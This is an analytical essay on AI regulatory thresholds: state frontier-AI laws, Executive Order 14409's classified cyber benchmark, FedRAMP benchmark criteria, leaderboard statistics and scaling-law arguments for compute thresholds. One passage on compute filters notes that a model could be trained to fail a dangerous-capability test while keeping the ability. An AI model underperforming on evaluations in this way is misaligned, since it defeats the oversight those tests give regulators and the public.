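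The two tests in SB 53 work separately. A start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but has hardly any sales is a frontier developer. It must publish basic information about the model on release and report critical incidents. It doesn't have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law requires only of large frontier developers. A company with $50 billion in revenue whose biggest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train has none of these duties.

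SB 1047 would have treated the start-up differently because its cost test measured spending on the model. A company that spent $150 million of its investors' money on one run would have had the full set of duties. The revenue test measures the company's sales, which are a better guide to whether it can afford compliance staff but don't show how capable its model is, and a start-up's model could be as capable as a large company's.

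The law also counts the compute that a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model could finish its main training run at 9 × 10^25 operations and pass 10^26 in post-training. A developer that counted only that run would wrongly conclude that the law didn't cover its model.

Legislators knew that the definitions would become outdated. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute figure starting in 2027, while SB 53 leaves changes to the legislature, which the Department of Technology advises through a yearly review. SB 53's approach gives developers more certainty but makes corrections slower.

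### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a cost test like the one in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, partly by replacing the cost test with a revenue test. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the act is modelled substantially on the California and New York laws. Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that no other state requires such an audit.

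| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties for developers with revenue above $500 million | Models above 10^26 operations; aimed at developers with revenue above $500 million | Modelled on the California and New York laws |
| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly, from January 2028 |
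| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

The audit requirement makes it matter more which companies are covered. An audit costs more than publishing a document, and the requirement restores part of what California dropped after the veto. An audit may also benefit the public more, because someone outside the company checks whether the company does what it promised.

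Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US market for AI, according to Dougherty. The consultancy KPMG suggests that similar state laws could become a national standard in practice while Congress has passed none. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds an emerging consensus, in which it includes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, but that consensus is about requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

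These adoptions are not independent support for 10^26, because California adopted a figure already in a federal order and the later laws borrowed from the earlier ones. If the figure was a poor choice in 2023, repeating it in more statutes has only made it harder to change.

### Executive Order 14409 replaces the number with a test

The federal government, meanwhile, moved to a different kind of measure. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this prompted the executive order Trump signed on 2 June.

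*Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets no threshold for compute or parameters. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to determine the score or level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects government systems, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

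The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit.

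The two orders differ in legal force as well as in measurement. Biden's order required companies to report information but didn't ask them to delay a release. Trump's order requires nothing of companies but invites them to hand over the model itself and plan its release around a government review.

### What a developer can know in advance

A developer subject to Biden's order could work out from its planned compute budget whether a model would cross the 10^26 threshold, as Meta could have done for Llama before training began.

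Developers can't make such a calculation under Executive Order 14409. A developer can run its own hacking tests on early versions of a model, but it doesn't know which tasks the government uses or what score counts. The threshold is classified too, and officials will share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A developer can ask the agency for a ruling, which may be more reliable than its own guess, but the developer then depends on the agency's answer.

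De Mooy (2026), an AI governance consultant, argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers should be able to predict before a training run ends whether a model will face review. De Mooy accepts that some details of the tests should stay secret, and points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the government published the key lengths at which encryption products needed a licence, and the performance figures for computer hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing a compute or capability threshold as a first screen and keeping the detailed tests secret.

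This division is reasonable because the case for secrecy applies mainly to the tests. Published test questions can end up in training data, which makes a high score less meaningful, and a good set of hacking tasks might help hackers. The government could name the kinds of capability that lead to a review without causing either problem. A named capability would be a less predictable trigger than a compute figure, though, because the developer would have to judge whether its model had it.

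### What outsiders can check

The reports under Biden's order went to the government, so the public would not have seen them. Outsiders with the right figures could still estimate a model's compute, and officials could also check the separate reports on clusters. If a company ran 50,000 chips for three months and reported no large model, officials could ask how it had used them.

Outside researchers can test a released model's hacking abilities, but because the benchmark is classified, they can't tell whether the NSA applied its threshold correctly or treated two companies alike. According to De Mooy, days after the order the administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing AI models, to stop publishing its assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to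 accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions rather than on verifiable evidence.

On 12 June 2026, the Department of Commerce used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them for 19 days. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the government now has a licensing system that is voluntary in name only.

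The sequence of events supports the claim that companies felt pressure to cooperate. It shows less about the framework, because the agencies hadn't finished it and the government used export law to act on Anthropic's models. The contrast with the abandoned 2025 export rule is more telling, because that rule would have applied to every closed model above a published figure, while the June 2026 controls applied to two models from one company.

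### What each measure tracks

The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 has one large advantage over training compute, because it measures an ability that could itself do damage. A model that hacks well scores highly whether its developer trained it with 10^25 or 10^27 operations. The benchmark can also reflect improvements from post-training or more efficient methods, which De Mooy lists among the ways a model can become more capable without crossing a compute threshold.

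The 2026 order's benchmark is also much narrower, because it covers only hacking. Training compute is a rough sign of general capability, so the 10^26 threshold could draw attention to a model whatever danger it posed. Biden's order named biological and chemical weapons and the evasion of human control as well as hacking. A model that could help somebody design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would score low on the new benchmark, and the 2026 order has no successor to the biological threshold of 10^23.

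A test also comes later than an estimate of compute. The order allows developers to consult the government about unfinished models, but Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that officials later encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. This makes the test results more relevant to what the public will use, but a dangerous model may already have been in use inside the company for months.

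Neither a count of operations for each model nor a hacking test on one model at a time covers the danger from groups of models working together. De Mooy points out that this danger can depend on which tools and data the models can reach, and on how one model's mistakes affect the others.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August 2026 deadline. The White House declined to publish it, although Constantin noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials presented the final version to companies at a meeting in early August but didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

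The public therefore knows about the framework only from leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It reportedly doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials from several agencies would carry out the 30-day review, during which companies would limit their employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it.

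The order uses a classified measure of hacking ability to determine which models are covered, but the leaked definition refers to "national security risks," which could include much more. Officials may use that measure to apply the broader wording, or they may have left themselves room to consider other dangers. "State-of-the-art" also makes the category relative, like the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities. A model could drop out because competitors had overtaken it, even if its hacking ability hadn't changed.

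Excluding open models departs even more clearly from measuring danger. If two models have identical hacking abilities, the framework covers the closed one but not the one that anybody can download. Users of the open model can also remove its safety measures, as Philipp Hacker had warned in Europe. Biden's order and SB 53 apply the same compute threshold to open and closed models.

There are practical and political explanations. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said that the framework is a way to cooperate with companies before release, and was never the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in the same article that the administration fears a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from China. Hoefer's explanation works for Chinese developers,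 who have little reason to cooperate, but not for American companies that plan to release open models, because the government could review those models before release in the same way as closed ones.

Smaller companies had the least information. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework included, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. People in the industry told Semafor that companies without a briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Many of these companies may never need to, since Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out those with less advanced systems. But the threshold is secret, so a company can't be sure that its system falls below it.

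On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act for the text, and it also asked for the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal basis (*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In October, Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, still listed which models the framework covers among the questions outsiders could not answer (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, but in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

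## Leaderboard ranks and benchmark scores in government procurement

As buyers of AI, governments can set conditions that would be hard to impose on a whole industry, such as requiring a model from the top of a leaderboard. The clearest attempt to write such a condition into purchasing rules was a US draft of January 2024, but officials dropped it five months later, before it took effect. The two memoranda on buying AI that the White House issued in 2025 contain no rank condition. Under them, agencies may request and weigh test scores, and the strictest requirements depend on how an agency plans to use the system.

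### A place in the top quartile

The draft came from FedRAMP, a program that checks the security of cloud services before federal agencies use them. The program is run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing. In his 2023 order, President Biden had told FedRAMP to speed up its reviews of chatbots, coding tools and image generators. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024) proposed moving as many as three products of each kind near the front of the queue.

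To qualify, a company had to name a benchmark, explain why it suited the product, and compare the product's score with a threshold. FedRAMP planned to set each threshold so that a passing product counted as "being in the top quartile of performance of that benchmark's leaderboard". Chatbot makers could choose from seven benchmarks, including MMLU. There were two benchmarks to choose from for coding tools and two for image generators.

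FedRAMP would have converted the rank into a fixed score on the day it published the final version. Companies would then have known what score they needed, and a new competitor couldn't have suddenly made them ineligible. But unless FedRAMP updated the score, nearly every new model might have passed within a year or two.

The threshold also depended on which models were on the leaderboard. The top quartile of a 40-model leaderboard is the best ten, but if developers add 40 weak models, it becomes the best 20, and ten more models qualify without having improved. For MMLU, the draft relied on a leaderboard of openly available models hosted by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, so a company selling a closed model would have had to meet a threshold based on a list that excluded its model.

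A top-quartile threshold was also an odd fit for FedRAMP's purpose. The draft said the benchmarks were meant to establish eligibility and were "not a quality assessment" of the product, but a product can be a chatbot without scoring in the top quartile. FedRAMP doesn't normally assess how well software works. Its former acting director, Brian Conrad, told FedScoop that when FedRAMP reviews an accounting system, it checks whether federal data in the system is secure, not whether the system adds correctly.

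The draft also set a minimum model size. A product had to use a "foundation model", which the draft defined, in the words of Biden's order, as having "at least tens of billions of parameters". Read literally, this would have excluded a product that ran on a 7-billion-parameter model, even one with a top-quartile score. FedRAMP might not have read it literally, because the same page gave accurate outputs more weight than the technical approach.

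Mistakes would have done fairly little harm, because a product that missed the threshold would have waited in the ordinary queue, and one that passed still had to meet the same security standards as every other product.

### Customers instead of scores

GSA received more than 200 comments on the draft. Ryan Palmer, an adviser to the program, said in Federal News Network's *FedRAMP finalizes ‘fast pass’ approval process for AI tools* that people generally liked the benchmarks but asked how they related to agencies' different uses. The final version came out on 27 June 2024. According to GSA's *Making access to AI a priority* (2024), services would "no longer be evaluated on pre-defined benchmarks". Companies would instead submit model cards, in which developers summarize a model's intended uses and limitations.

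FedRAMP said that keeping the benchmarks relevant would probably have required "an impractical amount of ongoing changes". It would use the model cards only to confirm that a product was the type of AI its maker advertised. This use suits the original purpose much better than a quartile does.

FedRAMP still had to decide which products to review first. FedRAMP's *Emerging Technologies Prioritization Criteria and Guidance* (2024) did this by scoring demand:

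- Each federal agency that already used the product, or would sponsor its review, counted for 1 point.
- Each indirect customer, meaning an already authorised cloud service that used the product, counted for half a point, up to a maximum of four customers.
- Each potential customer counted for a quarter of a point, up to a maximum of eight.

A company needed three points, at least one of them from a current agency customer. A company with one current customer, two indirect customers and four potential ones would have had enough points. A company with the maximum number of indirect and potential customers would have had four points, but it would still have failed if no agency used its product. If too many products qualified, those with the most demand went first.

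FedRAMP still used a ranking, but it now counted customers instead of comparing benchmark scores. This favours established suppliers, and a newcomer with a better model could lose to them. But the aim was to give agencies the tools they needed sooner, and agencies' demand is a much better guide to those needs than a score on multiple-choice questions.

Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the framework, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration scraps AI-focused framework for FedRAMP* (2025). That August, FedRAMP (2025) started giving priority to AI services again, this time to chatbots for everyday use by federal workers. A service must offer certain security and management features, keep customers' data separate, and be available through GSA's main purchasing program. Its maker must also show demand from at least five major agencies or have a recommendation from the government's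 council of chief information officers, and must be able to complete the security review within two months. None of the criteria involves a benchmark, a rank or model size. OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list.

### Scores as evidence and as disclosure

The case for using test results is stronger for face recognition, because the government's test measures the task that agencies buy the software to do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs companies' algorithms on the same data and publishes the results. The State Department chose IDEMIA's software to screen passport applications and cited its accuracy in these tests, according to Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers*.

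The State Department claimed that IDEMIA was more accurate than other suppliers that weren't Russian or Chinese. Six Russian and Chinese companies topped NIST's list. If the rules had required the top-ranked product, the department would have had to buy from one of them. Because it used the scores as evidence, it could also consider where a supplier came from.

The FBI plans to require vendors to have test results but not a particular rank, which leaves it free to decide later how good a result it needs. In a 2026 request for information about fingerprint, face and other matching algorithms, which Wilkinson quoted in FedScoop, it wrote that "Published NIST results will be a requirement for all vendors" who want to supply them. Biometric Update's *FBI seeks industry input on biometric algorithms for NGI modernization* adds that the FBI won't consider algorithms that fail to work with NIST's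 testing software by a deadline.

For language models, the current federal rules mainly require disclosure. In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to carry out an executive order against what Trump called "woke AI". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask every bidder for model, system or data cards, which often include benchmark scores. Agencies can also request "benchmark scores" on bias, helpfulness, honesty or accuracy. They must use this information to check that the model is truthful and politically neutral, but the memorandum sets no minimum score for either.

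A footnote also lets agencies use the disclosures to compare offers, provided that the tender includes relevant evaluation criteria. A number that a company supplied to show compliance can then affect who wins the contract. Requiring criteria in the tender is a reasonable safeguard for bidders because it tells them what the agency will count, but it doesn't make the scores more comparable, since bidders may have tested their models in different ways.

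### Sorting purchases by use

OMB's general rules on buying AI categorize purchases by use. The first version, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), set extra requirements for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced it with *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which has a single category, "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output "serves as the primary basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, access to housing or a job, or safety. Effects on critical infrastructure and sensitive government information also count.

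An agency must make an initial judgment about whether its planned use of AI is high-impact before it researches the market. Where practicable, it must tell bidders if the use is high-impact or could become so during the contract. The contract must then require the government's minimum practices for managing risk.

The size of the model plays no part in this. The 2024 memorandum's definition of AI, as reproduced in AGORA's *OMB Requirements for AI Acquisition in Government* (2024), stated that "no system should be considered too simple to qualify as covered AI" and gave a small number of parameters as an example of simplicity. The memorandum mentioned training compute only as one of the things that suppliers of agency-wide generative AI had to document. Under the current rules, a small model that decides who gets a housing subsidy is high-impact, while one of the largest models in the world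 is not if it only summarises meetings.

Sorting AI products by use works better in procurement than it would have in a law like California's SB 1047, because an agency decides what to use a product for and can write that into the contract. The agency is also trying to prevent different harms. A wrong decision about somebody's benefits is at least as likely to come from a weak model as from a powerful one, so a rule that covered only the largest models would miss many of the worst purchases.

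An agency can also run its own tests. Vought requires agencies to test products as far as practicable before choosing one. During the contract, they must evaluate the system with data that resembles what it will handle in practice and that the supplier can't see. These tests are a better measure of how well a system does the agency's work than a public benchmark, and companies can't train their models on the answers. But testing takes staff and time, so a small agency that can't test ten products has good reason to look at a leaderboard first, at least to draw up a shortlist.

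Use-based categories also have problems. They depend heavily on the words "primary basis", so a benefits office could argue that its caseworkers make the decisions, even if they accept the software's recommendation 99 times out of 100. A count of training operations leaves less room for that kind of argument. Agencies also buy chatbots for thousands of employees without knowing everything the employees will do with them. The 2024 memorandum suggested that agencies estimate the most common tasks and compare products on those, which is sensible but does little about a rare and dangerous use.

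### What a rank can show

Some of the best-known leaderboards, such as the one that began as Chatbot Arena, rank models by users' votes. A user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site then turns the votes into ratings similar to the Elo ratings of chess players. Leaving ties aside, the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one model beats the other:

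chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

If A leads by 20 points, the exponent is −20/400, or −0.05. Ten to the power of −0.05 is 0.891, and 1 divided by 1.891 is 0.529, so A wins about 53% of the comparisons. With a 100-point lead, A would win 64%, and with a 400-point lead, 91%.

It takes many votes to detect a lead of 20 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of direct comparisons. After 100 comparisons between two models, the margin of error on the win rate is about 10 percentage points, so the model that won 53% could still be the weaker one. It takes roughly 1,200 comparisons to shrink the margin to 3 percentage points, just enough to distinguish 53% from an even match. Leaderboards also use each model's results against other opponents, which helps, but neighbouring models can still be too close to separate.

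Ranks don't show the size of these gaps. If five models are each four points apart, the first leads the fifth by 16 points and would beat it in only 52% of comparisons, yet a rule that accepted the top three would exclude the fifth. If a sixth model is 100 points below the fifth, the gap between those two is much larger than the gap between first and fifth, even though they are only one place apart. A buyer using such a leaderboard should look at the ratings and their margins of error, and treat models within the margin as tied.

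Even a large, well-measured lead is an average over the questions voters happened to ask. A model that wins 64% of the time overall may lose on tax law, and an agency that needs help with tax law can't tell this from the overall rank.

A model's rank also drops when competitors improve, so a rank would be an awkward condition in a contract that runs for several years. An agency that required a top-five model throughout would have to replace a product that still did its job. Vought instead encourages set performance standards, which stay the same whatever competitors release. The supplier would have to meet them before installing a new version, or go back to the old version if the new one falls short.

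If nobody has manipulated the leaderboard, a high rank is evidence of skill or popularity, but not of safety. Voters reward answers they like, and a voter who asks for something dangerous may prefer the model that provides it. MMLU scores don't show whether a model leaks personal data or invents legal citations. The classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409 comes closer to measuring danger. A high score there is a reason for government review, but an agency buying a tool to find flaws in its own software would count the same score in the product's favour.

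## The theoretical case for treating compute as a sign of risk

The case for compute thresholds depends on three claims: more training compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error makes the model more capable, and greater capability raises the risk of harm. If all three hold, regulators should look first at the models trained with the most compute.

### From compute to prediction error

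A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers measure its prediction error as "loss", which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Scaling laws are formulas that relate loss to the resources used in training. The best-known comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues modelled loss as

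L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α and β from their own training runs. The exponents α and β determine how fast these two errors shrink as N and D grow. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a larger model and more data.

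*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, recovered precise values for the constants from comments in the original paper's source files:

L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849

Hoffmann's team trained its own model, Chinchilla, on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the formula gives these results for a model at each of the two main legal thresholds:

| | 10^25 operations (EU) | 10^26 operations (California) |
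|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 289 billion | 913 billion |
| Training tokens | 5.8 trillion | 18.3 trillion |
| Error that always remains | 1.693 | 1.693 |
| Error from limited size | 0.053 | 0.036 |
| Error from limited data | 0.095 | 0.068 |
| Loss | 1.841 | 1.797 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.044, or about 2%. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rises from 15.9% to 16.6%. The formula can support using compute as a measure, but it has no step at either threshold or anywhere else, so it gives no reason to set a threshold at one number rather than another.

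Compute alone doesn't determine the loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-3 and other early flagship models were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. With two tokens per parameter, a run of 10^25 operations would reach a loss of 1.861. At Chinchilla's ratio, a developer could reach the same loss with about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold. Many developers now deliberately do the opposite, training small models on far more data than the formula recommends because small models are cheaper to run.

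There is good evidence for this first link, that more compute produces a better predictor, but weaker evidence for the exact relationship. According to the survey, Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from the early stages of training, which led them to favour models that were too large for their data. *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted Hoffmann's formula to 240 data points and got significantly different values for E and β, though not for the other three constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold under different ways of counting the parameters. But *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula was poor at predicting the loss of large runs from small ones, and got worse as the gap in compute grew. This limits its use to regulators, who most want to know about models larger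 than any yet built. Still, none of this work suggests that a developer who keeps the same methods and uses more compute sensibly will get a worse predictor.

### From prediction error to capability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has nothing to do with weapons or hacking. Heim and Koessler accept that the link between loss and performance on practical tasks isn't always smooth. On a few tasks larger models did worse, though on some of those the usual trend returned with further scaling. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of arithmetic, where early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero at addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when performance jumped well above chance. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that code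 generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved much more erratically.

Some researchers think the jumps in ability come from how people score the tests. If a task has ten steps and the model must get all of them right, steady improvement on each step looks like a sudden new ability. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes the task in 0.6% of attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds in 11% of attempts, and at 95% in 60%.

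This explanation makes the jumps easier to understand, but they are just as dangerous, because a cyberattack that needs ten correct steps also fails unless all ten are correct. A forecaster who knew the steps and could measure each one might predict the jump, but nobody has a list of the steps for most of the harms that worry legislators.

Unpredictable abilities are a reason to examine any model larger than those already tested, as Heim and Koessler stress. This unpredictability is also a reason to doubt that anyone can say in advance how much compute a particular danger requires, as Hooker stresses. Together, these points support a threshold tied to the largest models that evaluators understand well, which would have to move as that understanding grew.

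### From capability to harm

A more capable model can help people cause more serious harm. People also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures affect more of them. But Heim and Koessler concede in a footnote that capable models can also be more accurate and harder to trick, which reduces the risk of failure, and that nobody has the data to say which effect is larger. The risk also depends on whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders, since both can use, for example, a model that finds software flaws.

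Some harms grow with model size. Hooker cites research showing that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and to memorise more rare items from their training data, which they can leak. But these effects appear in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations, so they can't explain why the EU's extra duties start there. Lawmakers set the thresholds as precautions against harms they expected from greater scale.

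Compute can be a weak predictor of risk even if each of the three links between them is fairly strong. Suppose the correlation at each link is 0.8, the relationships are linear and the errors at each link are independent. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. The 0.8 is invented, but the real correlations would have to be very high for their product to stay high.

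Compute is also least informative near the legal threshold, where the law relies on it most. It is a good way to tell a model trained with 10^21 operations from one trained with 10^26. It is of little use for telling apart models trained with 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 operations, yet only the second falls under the EU's presumption.

### Heim and Koessler's first filter

Heim and Koessler's proposal can work even if the correlation between compute and risk is weak, because it uses compute to separate the few models that might be dangerous from the many that almost certainly aren't. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological assessments, which start by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The agency carries out the full assessment only if it does.

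Compute is easy to measure, known early and open to outside checks. Proponents of using it as a sign of risk argue that it is also hard to reduce without sacrificing capability, if the architecture and training method stay the same. Benchmark scores lack this protection, because a developer could train a model to fail the test while the model kept the underlying ability. Since compute is known early, a developer that plans a large model can tighten security before the training run, when there is nothing to steal yet.

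They would keep compute out of most AI law, because bias in a hiring tool depends mainly on how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright or privacy just as a large one can. Even above the threshold, they want test results to determine which safety measures a developer must keep, and they would let the developer drop any that prove unnecessary.

As of mid-2024, they described three options for the threshold. A threshold of 10^26 operations would target models beyond the existing frontier and catch few harmless ones. One at 10^25 would cover the frontier, where some models already showed warning signs. One at 10^24 would add a margin of safety but burden many developers whose models later proved harmless. The right level could rise as evaluators learned that models of a given size were safe, or fall as better methods got more from each operation.

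This is a persuasive case for compute over other measures available before training, but it depends on someone carrying out the second stage. Without evaluators who can clear a harmless model, the filter becomes the final decision, a use that Heim and Koessler advise against.

### Hooker and the California report

Hooker, a computer scientist, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her essay's most damaging point is that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over a higher or lower figure, which fits the drafting history in Brussels and Washington. Heim and Koessler respond that the essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. This is partly fair, since a duty to notify a regulator was never supposed to make a model safe by itself. But it doesn't answer the objection that the figures are unjustified,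 because a threshold set in the wrong place lets dangerous models through even if its purpose is modest.

Hooker also argues that fixed limits suit quantities with a stable, bell-shaped distribution, such as birth weight, whereas training compute is heavily skewed and changes fast. The rapid change is the problem, because the capability a developer gets from 10^25 operations changes over time. The shape of the distribution seems irrelevant. A legal limit on blood alcohol works because a given level impairs driving about as much from year to year, whatever the distribution among drivers.

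Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts itself. Each year, regulators would examine the top 5% to 10% of models on an index that combined compute with other measures, including tests for the specific risks that concern the government. The EU's poverty line is also relative, set at 60% of median income. New AI safety institutes would get a predictable number of models to examine and could build expertise. One drawback, shared with FedRAMP's top quartile, is that a model's status would depend on which other models were counted. Developers also couldn't be sure of a model's status before training it. If half of a year's models were dangerous, a 10% cut-off would miss most of them.

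The experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 took a middle position. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise that compute "should not be used alone" and that, if lawmakers use it, it may work best as an initial filter. They object that different types of model need very different amounts of compute, and that compute does not measure how companies distribute a model or how widely people adopt it. They recommend choosing a measure that suits the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups could use headcount or revenue, while one meant to prevent cyberattacks could use the results of hacking tests. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Those who discussed compute disagreed about its usefulness, but all acknowledged significant flaws.

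Heim and Koessler also reject using compute alone, so they differ little from the California experts. SB 53 differs more from both because no evaluation follows its compute test. Its revenue test also conflicts somewhat with the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, who caution against customary company-level measures because a small developer can build an influential and risky model, as DeepSeek showed. But the revenue test applies only to companies that have already trained a frontier model, so it doesn't cover a large retailer that is experimenting with AI.

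### Rules, standards and the presumption between them

Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as "drive no faster than 50 kilometres per hour", from standards, such as "drive at a safe speed". Lawmakers settle the content of a rule in advance, while officials and courts work out what a standard requires in each case. The speed limit is easy to enforce, but it forbids driving at 55 on an empty road and permits 50 in thick fog. The standard can give the right result in both situations, but somebody has to judge every case, and drivers are less sure what the law allows.

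The AI Act uses both a rule, "more than 10^25 operations", and a standard, capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. Whether a rule or a standard is better depends partly on the number of cases. Suppose a proper evaluation costs €100,000 and developers release 2,000 models a year. Evaluating them all would cost €200 million, while evaluating only the 40 picked out by a compute rule would cost €4 million. That saving has to be weighed against the harm from any dangerous models among the other 1,960. If there were only 60 models, evaluating all of them would cost €6 million, and the rule would save too little to justify many mistakes.

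Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, expect the EU to end up closer to the second situation. They think the number of companies whose models might pose systemic risk will remain manageable for the AI Office, so the compute threshold should matter less as the office gains experience. They contrast this with EU merger control, where simple thresholds stay useful because cases come from the entire economy. The argument works well for developers the office already knows but is weaker for an obscure company with a dangerous model, because the office has to find the company before it can apply any standard. Meyers and colleagues also point out that the rule leads companies and officials to spend their time establishing whether a model crossed the threshold instead of what it can do.

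The AI Act's rebuttable presumption combines a rule with a standard. The compute rule settles ordinary cases with little effort. The standard is available for contested cases, where the developer, which knows its model best, has to produce the evidence.

The harder the presumption is to rebut, the less the standard matters in practice. A developer will try to rebut it only if the likely saving exceeds the cost of making its case. If the extra duties would cost it €2 million and it has a 10% chance of success, the attempt is worth at most €200,000. Under the Act, rebuttals are meant to succeed only "exceptionally", so many developers will probably comply without arguing, and for them the presumption will work much like a plain rule. Adding a model to the category is also easier than removing one. Meyers and colleagues infer that lawmakers worried more about missing a risky model than about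 burdening a harmless one.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a warning about using any proxy in this way. Hooker quotes it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Hooker's example is the Soviet Union's five-year plans, which set targets for the quantity of goods. Output grew for decades, but the goods were often so poor that people threw them away immediately.

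Goodhart's law applies when people can change a measure without changing the thing it stands for. Compute should therefore resist it as long as a developer that cuts compute also loses capability. A developer that had planned a run of 10^26 operations and cut it to 10^25 to avoid the EU's duties would give up the full 0.044 improvement in loss that the scaling formula predicts, and competitors would overtake it, so it would usually do better to comply. One that had planned 1.2 × 10^25 would give up only about 0.004, so it has good reason to trim its run.

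This resistance also depends on the developer having no other route to the same capability. A developer could train a small model on the answers of a large one, or let a model below the threshold use more compute when answering questions. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes the second route as a threat to the whole approach. If the rules for counting compute are vague, a developer may also be able to lower the reported figure without changing the model.

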